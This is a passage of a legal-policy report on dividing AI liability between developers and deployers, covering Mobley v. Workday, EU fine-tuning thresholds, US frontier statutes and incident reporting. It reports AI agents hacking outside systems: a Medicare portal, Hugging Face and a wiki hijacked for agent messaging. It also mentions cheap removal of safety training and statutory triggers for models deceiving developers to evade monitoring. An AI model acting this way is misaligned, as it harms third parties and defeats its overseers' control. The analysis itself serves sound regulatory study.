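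| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider sets it; deployer knows the actual use | Provider has the training and test data; deployer has the inputs and logs | Mainly the deployer |

Under all four regimes, some company knows what the system will be used for before it affects anyone. Hiring law is the least settled of the four, because Title VII was written for employers, unions and employment agencies, not software vendors.

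### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2017 and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it only sells software. But Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates. An employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort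 applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40 has not delegated that function to the spreadsheet's maker, whereas Workday's tools allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they have no intent to discriminate. Under Workday's reading, the statutes don't cover the vendor, so nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination. This gap is the best argument for treating vendors as agents, and the EU's Court of Justice closed a similar one in *SCHUFA*.

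The theory is weak on control. An agent normally works under the control of the person it acts for, but employers can't see how Workday's software scores people. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Workday's customers keep that right because they can switch features off, override results or cancel the contract. This argument is convincing for software that each customer configures. Chang also argues that a recommendation should count as a decision if recruiters almost never override it. Research on automation bias supports this, but applicants would need evidence of how each employer's recruiters behaved.

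The 2024 order dismissed the intentional discrimination claims for lack of facts showing intent. It also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday does not find candidates for employers. The disparate-impact claims survived. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants across the country join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday is directly liable for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers are liable. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact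 claims under the federal age statute, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday may still win that point later, since two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that applicants can't bring such claims, as HR Dive notes.

The case is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which it says could include millions of people, and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that recruiters made the decisions. It also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is weaker than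 it looks, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections wherever they applied. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the tools discriminate.

The dispute also shows how hard it is for applicants to get the data they need. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they had obtained did not include it. Workday had tested its tools for bias, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge ruled in May that attorney-client privilege protects the testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results.

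Applicants who sued another vendor, Eightfold, in January 2026 relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute instead. Eightfold recommends candidates to recruiters and does not reject anyone itself, so Chang considers the agent theory weaker against it. If the credit statute applies, Eightfold is treated like a credit bureau and the employer like a lender, and applicants can see their files and dispute errors without proving discrimination.

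### What developers must tell downstream companies

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so Article 53 of the AI Act requires its developer to describe the model for others. The European Commission's *General FAQ* distinguishes two sets of documents. The first is for the AI Office, which can request details of the model's architecture, training, data, computing resources and energy use. The second is for companies that build the model into their own systems, and the developer must provide it even if they don't ask. It covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its inputs and outputs, how to integrate it, and where the training data came from.

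A firm building a CV screener would learn from this how to connect the model and roughly what its developer trained it on. The Commission's list does not include results of bias tests on CVs, so the firm would probably have to run its own tests. It is at least well placed to do this because it knows what the tool is for.

Teichmann argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. For a bank's scoring system, all four point largely to the bank. For the CV screener, they point to different parties, because the developer controls how the model is trained while the firm can best foresee how recruiters will use it.

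Developers of free, open-source models do not have to produce either set of documents, unless the model has systemic risk. Teichmann attributes this exemption to the developer's loss of control over a model that anyone can download. The European Commission (2025) gives different reasons in its guidelines on general-purpose models: open models help innovation, and publishing a model's weights and architecture already makes it fairly transparent. The Commission's explanation fits the rule better, because the exemption excludes models with systemic risk, where losing control matters most.

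### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. The AI Act does not specify how much fine-tuning turns a company into the provider of a new model. The Commission considers the company a provider only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines set an indicative threshold for fine-tuning at one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

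Suppose a recruitment software firm downloads a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the original run took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The marker is one third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens of CVs and recruiters' notes would take the firm 4.2 × 10^19 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the marker.

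The firm would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the marker. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so a third of the compute means a third of the data. This is roughly why the Commission chose a relative threshold. Fine-tuning on the same text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold would have treated the two differently.

If the firm doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines lower the marker to a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The firm's model is below the systemic-risk threshold, so its marker would be 3.3 × 10^22 operations, which the firm would reach with about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Customers can therefore reach the marker with less training when a developer doesn't disclose its compute, though a firm with only 100 million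 tokens would still fall short of it.

A modifier that passes the threshold must document only its changes and its new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models, including risk assessment and notifying the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such extensive training will change the risks. When it published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

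Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B using one graphics processor and less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in two sets of tests. The modification used a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train the original model, but it changed the behaviour a regulator would care about.

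The Commission could still treat someone as a provider if they modified a model using less than a third of its original compute. Its guidelines call the one-third threshold only "indicative", and Technology's Legal Edge interprets them as requiring a case-by-case assessment. The FAQ is less flexible, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document binds the courts. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour. This would be a better measure of danger, but it would require testing the model before and after the change, whereas anyone with the figures can calculate compute quickly.

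It can also be unclear who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service and never holds the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. If so, the developer could remain responsible for a version trained on the customer's data.

### Why the American frontier statutes leave out deployers

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have no equivalent of the AI Act's deployer, so a business that uses a frontier model without training one has no duties under them. This is sensible for most of the harms they cover. A model that escapes its developer's control during internal testing has no deployer yet, and if someone steals the weights or misuses the model for a crime, the deployer is the person the law is meant to stop.

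Regulating developers rather than deployers works less well for AI agents that businesses use to run important equipment. Suppose a power company gives an agent the passwords to its control systems and lets it act without approval. The developer can train the agent to be careful, but only the power company can limit its permissions. The frontier statutes place no duty on the power company, so the public has to rely on electricity network rules, most of which regulators wrote before such agents existed.

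### An open-weight model altered by a stranger

Suppose someone downloads a frontier model with public weights, removes its safeguards for a few hundred dollars and posts the result, which a criminal then uses to write malware. Under the EU's marker, the person who modified the model falls far short of becoming a provider. The original provider still has to assess systemic risk, and it should expect small modifications like this one, because the Commission treats only very large ones as unforeseeable.

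In the United States, California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its risk assessment by the time it releases a model. The law counts the computing power used in the original training run towards a modified model's total, so an outsider who modifies the model might technically be a frontier developer who owes a transparency report, though someone who removes safeguards to help criminals is unlikely to file one.

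SB 1047 would have extended the original developer's duty of care to modified versions of its model, unless the modifier had spent at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Supporters of open models objected that no developer could safely publish weights on those terms. That is a real drawback, but without such a rule, people harmed by a modified model may have nobody to sue except a modifier they can't find.

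The EU and American approaches both depend on what the developer does before release, so the developer should test a version of the model with the safeguards removed. Discrimination law is more lenient toward developers who release open weights. Chang argues that a company that only publishes a model is not the agent of an employer who runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

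### A model the developer never releases

A laboratory may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The laboratory is then both developer and deployer, so dividing duties between the two roles achieves nothing.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models depend on the provider placing the model on the EU market. The Commission treats internal use as placing it on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service offered to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its public chatbot may meet this test. Using the model only to research its successor may not, although that could also be dangerous. If the laboratory intends to release the model, its duty to assess systemic risks starts with the main training run, but a model it intends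 to keep to itself may never come under the rules.

The American approach is better here. California and New York require large developers' frameworks to cover internal use of their models, even models they never release.

### An employer that builds its own hiring tool

If an employer builds a CV screener on a commercial frontier model, the American frontier statutes don't help a rejected applicant, because discrimination is not among the catastrophic risks they address. The AI Act divides responsibility much better. It treats the employer as both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, and from December 2027 the employer will have to manage the system's risks, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The employer is well placed to do this because it knows the job and can track whom the tool rejects.

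An employer could take on a provider's duties by accident. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a company may become a system's new provider if it modifies the system in a way that makes it high-risk, and that the intended purpose of a general-purpose system can be hard to determine. Under Article 25 of the Act, a change of purpose that makes the system high-risk is enough. An employer that starts ranking job applicants with an ordinary office chatbot could therefore owe a provider's duties for a product it did not make. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate with the employer, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system.

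In an American court, the applicant could sue the employer and might try to sue the model's developer as the employer's agent. Unlike a spreadsheet, the model helps choose candidates, as Workday's tools allegedly do. But the developer of a general-purpose model has not agreed to screen anyone's applicants, and the employer wrote the instructions. Chang draws a similar line with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in Georgia in 2025. The journalist chose the prompt and judged the answer, so on Chang's analysis the journalist remained the decision-maker. This case would be closer to Workday's if the developer sold a ready-made recruiting assistant that rejected applicants by itself.

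### Colorado's rule on shifting liability

Vendors often try to settle these questions by contract, for example with an indemnity clause that requires the employer to reimburse the vendor for any discrimination claim. Colorado's 2026 statute voids indemnity clauses for such claims from January 2027. According to Goodwin, courts will instead divide liability under anti-discrimination law by relative fault. A developer is liable if the deployer used the software as intended and it materially influenced the decision. The deployer is responsible for its own decisions and for uses the developer did not intend.

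Suppose rejected applicants win $1 million and the court finds the developer 70 per cent at fault. The developer owes $700,000 and can't shift that cost to the employer by contract. The statute also rules out joint and several liability, under which the applicants could collect the whole sum from either company. If the developer has gone bankrupt, they get only the employer's $300,000. The GDPR imposes joint and several liability, which protects the injured person better but can leave one company paying for the other's fault.

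Chang argues that vendor liability would not cripple the industry because vendors and employers can reallocate it through indemnity clauses, the normal way for companies to allocate risk. That makes sense when both sides can negotiate, but a small employer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, and a vendor that can pass on every claim has less reason to test for bias. Goodwin expects Colorado's rule to encourage both parties to test, even though the statute no longer requires impact assessments.

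Goodwin also expects developers to define intended uses more clearly in their contracts. A cautious developer could define them too narrowly, for example by declaring that its screening tool is intended only for employers that have a trained person review every rejection. An employer that skipped some reviews would then have used the tool in an unintended way, and more of the liability would shift to that employer even without an indemnity clause. Courts will have to decide whether such a condition describes a realistic use of the product or is in effect an indemnity clause.

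SB 1047, a 2024 frontier AI bill, contained a version of this rule before Colorado law did. Its clause would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access to the developer's products.

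## Incident reports and enforcement

A court can divide blame between a developer and a deployer only after somebody finds out what the model did. People who are refused a loan know about it, but when a frontier model does something dangerous, its developer may be the only one able to notice. Frontier AI laws therefore require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities.

### Older duties to report

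Under the GDPR, an organisation must notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. New York's Department of Financial Services has imposed a similar rule on banks and insurers since 2017. They must report a serious cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred and, since 2023, an extortion payment within 24 hours.

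Colorado's 2024 act came closest to an incident-reporting rule in automated-decision law, though nobody ever had to file a report under it. A developer that discovered its system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. Deployers had the same period to tell the attorney general about discrimination they found. The long period made sense because discrimination usually shows up in months of accumulated decisions.

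Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 55, under which providers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office.

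### Frontier deadlines and triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

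Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a nearly identical list for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* does the same for Illinois. The deadlines differ much more. IRMI reproduces New York's. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets four, depending on the harm.

| Text | Deadline | When the clock starts | What the developer reports | Recipient |
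|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | Discovery | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | 72 hours | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
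| All three states | 24 hours | Discovery | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable police or public safety authority |
| Code of Practice (EU) | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Code of Practice (EU) | 5 days | Same | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same |
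| Code of Practice (EU) | 10 days | Same | Death | Same |
| Code of Practice (EU) | 15 days | Same | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights law | Same |

Signatories of the Code must update their report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and send a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The 72-hour deadline for incident reports predates New York's choice of its financial regulator to receive them, although that choice suggests the deadline came from the regulator's own cybersecurity rule. SB 1047 included the deadline in 2024, and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes it in the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which sent reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The 2026 amendment moved the reports to the Department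 of Financial Services and allowed the 72 hours to run from a "determination" that an incident has occurred, as the department's rule for banks does. The alternative starting point, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, resembles the one in a 2022 federal statute on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which also allows 72 hours.

The American 72-hour deadlines more likely come from data-breach and cybersecurity law than from Colorado's duty. Colorado's duty had a different period, concerned a different harm, and required developers to warn deployers, which no American frontier statute does.

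The EU Code borrows from the law on high-risk systems. Its reporting deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days match those in Article 73, and its triggers closely follow the Act's definition of a serious incident. The drafters added the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. Article 73 in turn borrowed its deadlines from EU rules on medical devices, which have used the same three since 2017.

### The Medicare portal breach

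In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that lacked a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

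OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency, Services Australia, at an address it keeps for public tip-offs, and staff first saw the message the next day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the agent reached four Australian government systems. OpenAI has said it wanted to give agencies a complete account and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

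The table applies the frontier texts as if each had been in force, with the clock starting on 12 August.

| Text | Would it have required a report? | To whom, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (actually in force) | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services, 27 August |
| RAISE Act, original version | Probably, if the model was within New York's reach | Attorney general and homeland security division, 15 August |
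| RAISE Act, amended | Probably not | Department of Financial Services, 15 August |
| SB 315 | Probably not | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 15 August |
| Code of Practice | Arguably | AI Office, 17 August |

In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, SB 53's definition of an incident does not depend on where the harm occurs. The main obstacle is that nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth trigger requires deception of the developer, but the published facts concern an intrusion into someone else's server.

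New York's original definition would have worked better. According to PYMNTS, it included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. The incident also had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but hacking a government website to finish a research task is fairly good evidence of that. The amendment that aligned New York with California removed the autonomous-behaviour trigger.

Signatories to the Code commit to reporting any "serious" cyberattack by their models within five days, at any point in a model's life, including before release. OpenAI, a signatory, could argue that reading statistical files was not serious, or that the AI Act does not govern an internal agent's attack on an Australian server.

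The older laws would not have helped. The GDPR places the duty to report a breach on the organisation that holds the data. Here that would have been the victim, Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach for nearly 12 weeks. New York's cybersecurity rule applies only to financial companies, and Colorado's act concerned discrimination.

None of the frontier texts would have required OpenAI to tell Australia either, however quickly it reported to California or the EU. Breach law handles this well by requiring separate notice to the people affected. A frontier statute could similarly require a developer to warn the owner of any system its model has entered within days, and to give a full account later. The owner has to fix the vulnerability and can't wait for the developer to finish investigating.

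### Near misses and incidents inside a company

Safety regulators usually learn more from near misses than from disasters because near misses are much more common. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, therefore count events that "did or could have caused harm" as incidents. The Code defines a near miss in much the same way, but signatories need to mention near misses only as background to a serious incident. In the American statutes, only the reporting trigger for deceptive models covers an event that has harmed nobody, and the developer decides whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

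A duty to report every near miss could produce more reports than officials can read. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million involved a near miss, each billion runs would yield 1,000 reports, and an official who spent two hours on each would need about a year to read them. At one run in 10,000, the same official would need about 100 years.

A narrower trigger would keep the number of reports manageable. The law could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company, even if no harm follows. That would have covered the Medicare breach without requiring anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Reports about events that stay inside the company could remain voluntary, with some protection for those who file them. American aviation works roughly like this. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA,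 and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

The largest problem in the Medicare case was the 54 days OpenAI took to find and document the breach, which shorter reporting deadlines would not have reduced. OpenAI then took another 29 days to report it. Every deadline in the table starts running only when the developer learns something, so a developer that never reviews its logs may never trigger one. California and New York ask developers to describe how they identify incidents, but neither sets a standard for how closely to watch an internal agent. Requiring developers to review any internal run with internet access within, say, a week would have helped Australia more than cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

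### Penalties and who can impose them

Many automated-decision laws let affected people start a case themselves. Under the GDPR, anyone can complain to a data protection authority or sue for compensation. Workers can sue under Title VII after filing a charge with a federal agency. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer can generally claim between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving any loss, so a class action on behalf of 10,000 people can cost a company at least $1 million. Some laws don't let individuals sue. In Colorado, for example, only the attorney general can enforce the state's two automated-decision statutes.

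State authorities enforce the penalties in the frontier statutes. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and both add $1,000 a day for failing to file the required disclosure statement. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

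The table compares the maximum penalties with the $500 million revenue floor for large frontier developers and with the revenue of a hypothetical company forty times as large.

| Penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York and Illinois) | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | 0.6% | 0.015% |
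| $10 million (first violation, original RAISE Act) | 2% | 0.05% |
| $30 million (later violations, original RAISE Act) | 6% | 0.15% |
| €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (EU) | At least 3% | 3% |

The company with $20 billion in revenue earns $1 million, California's largest fine for one violation, in about 26 minutes. If it had promised a safety test in its framework and skipping the test would save $15 million, the fine would not deter it. An attorney general might count several violations, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents. Those consequences probably matter more than the fine to a company of this size.

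SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to large developers, those above the revenue floor. A well-funded laboratory with no sales could therefore ignore the 15-day deadline without facing a fine under the act. New York's penalty clause has the same gap.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Next Web reports that the AI Office had a 36-person enforcement unit when its enforcement powers began. Until then, the European Commission had relied on technical discussions to improve providers' practices. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

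Two incidents from the summer then became the first test of the new powers. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more about their security, external evaluation and monitoring. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events.

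As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It could open formal proceedings in December, though Faisal (2026) says in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the decision may slip to January. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

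OpenAI has also filed an EU incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring and used to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not reveal when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

Four months is too short to judge the EU system. One clear advantage it has over the American statutes is that the AI Office can demand information about an incident even if the provider denies it was reportable. New York's financial regulator may come closer to having this power, since its new office can write rules that require further reports.

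### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites the Medicare breach and other attacks by AI agents. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.

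California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets private plaintiffs seek a court order to stop them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the suit names five practices, including self-improving AI systems and the development of superintelligence. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded.

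An order to stop is the only useful remedy for a catastrophe that has not happened, because the people a future pandemic would kill can't identify themselves now, and compensation afterwards would be worth little to them. But the statute is a poor fit in another way, because since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could meet this requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to fight an insurer's policy. The four nonprofits could make the same argument about their own work on AI, but their right to sue would then depend on the loss of a few salaries, not on the millions of deaths they want to prevent.

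They would still have to show that frontier development is unlawful or unfair. A model's break-in is good evidence for this because hacking is already illegal. An executive's estimate of the chance of disaster shows that the company takes the risk seriously, but not that it has broken a law. If such statements were enough to stop a company's work, executives would soon stop making them. The developers can also argue that the legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose to regulate its development rather than forbid it. And a judge who granted the request would set policy for an industry based on the evidence in one case, with no power over developers abroad.

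Private suits could work better with a narrower aim. Under the federal Clean Water Act, people affected by pollution can sue a factory that exceeds its permit, after giving regulators 60 days to act, and any penalty goes to the Treasury. A frontier statute could likewise let an outside group ask a court to make a developer follow its published framework or file an overdue report. The judge would only have to compare the developer's conduct with its promises. SB 53 may already permit similar suits, because it reserves civil penalties for the attorney general but does not mention injunctions, and California courts often let plaintiffs use the unfair competition statute to enforce laws that give them no right to sue. New York and Illinois expressly deny any private right to sue under their acts.

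Outsiders would have trouble using such a right, because incident reports are confidential in all these systems. California will publish only anonymous annual totals from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. An outside group will rarely know that a report is overdue unless someone inside the company tells it.

### Employees as complainants

Frontier statutes protect whistleblowers partly because they have no equivalent of the rejected applicant who can complain under automated-decision law. An employee who sees a dangerous test result can complain before anyone has been harmed, and knows more about the danger than any victim would.

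SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors. Illinois has similar rules.

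SB 53's whistleblower provisions give employees a private right to sue, which the law gives nobody else. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their firing, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A court can order the developer to undo the retaliation while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. The drafters drew on employment law for these protections. The provisions' phrase about danger to public health or safety closely follows a federal statute that protects government workers, and has no counterpart in credit or hiring law.

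The definition of a covered employee includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes an engineer on another team who notices an agent's strange activity. It also excludes contractors and outside evaluators, because they are not employees. Other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations but not every report of a danger that is still legal. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, judging by the headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, so employees there have only the state's general labour law.

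The EU lets a wider range of people complain. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy company culture is that the company does not retaliate against "any person" who gives regulators work-related information about systemic risk. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) notes that users can also report suspected violations confidentially.

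If a member of OpenAI's security team had warned Australia in August, a month before the company did, SB 53 would not have protected the employee, because it doesn't cover disclosures to foreign governments. It would have protected a report to California's attorney general only if the employee reasonably believed that the breach revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and the act probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. California's general law would probably have protected a report of suspected hacking to state authorities, but it is less certain that it would have protected an email to the Australian government.
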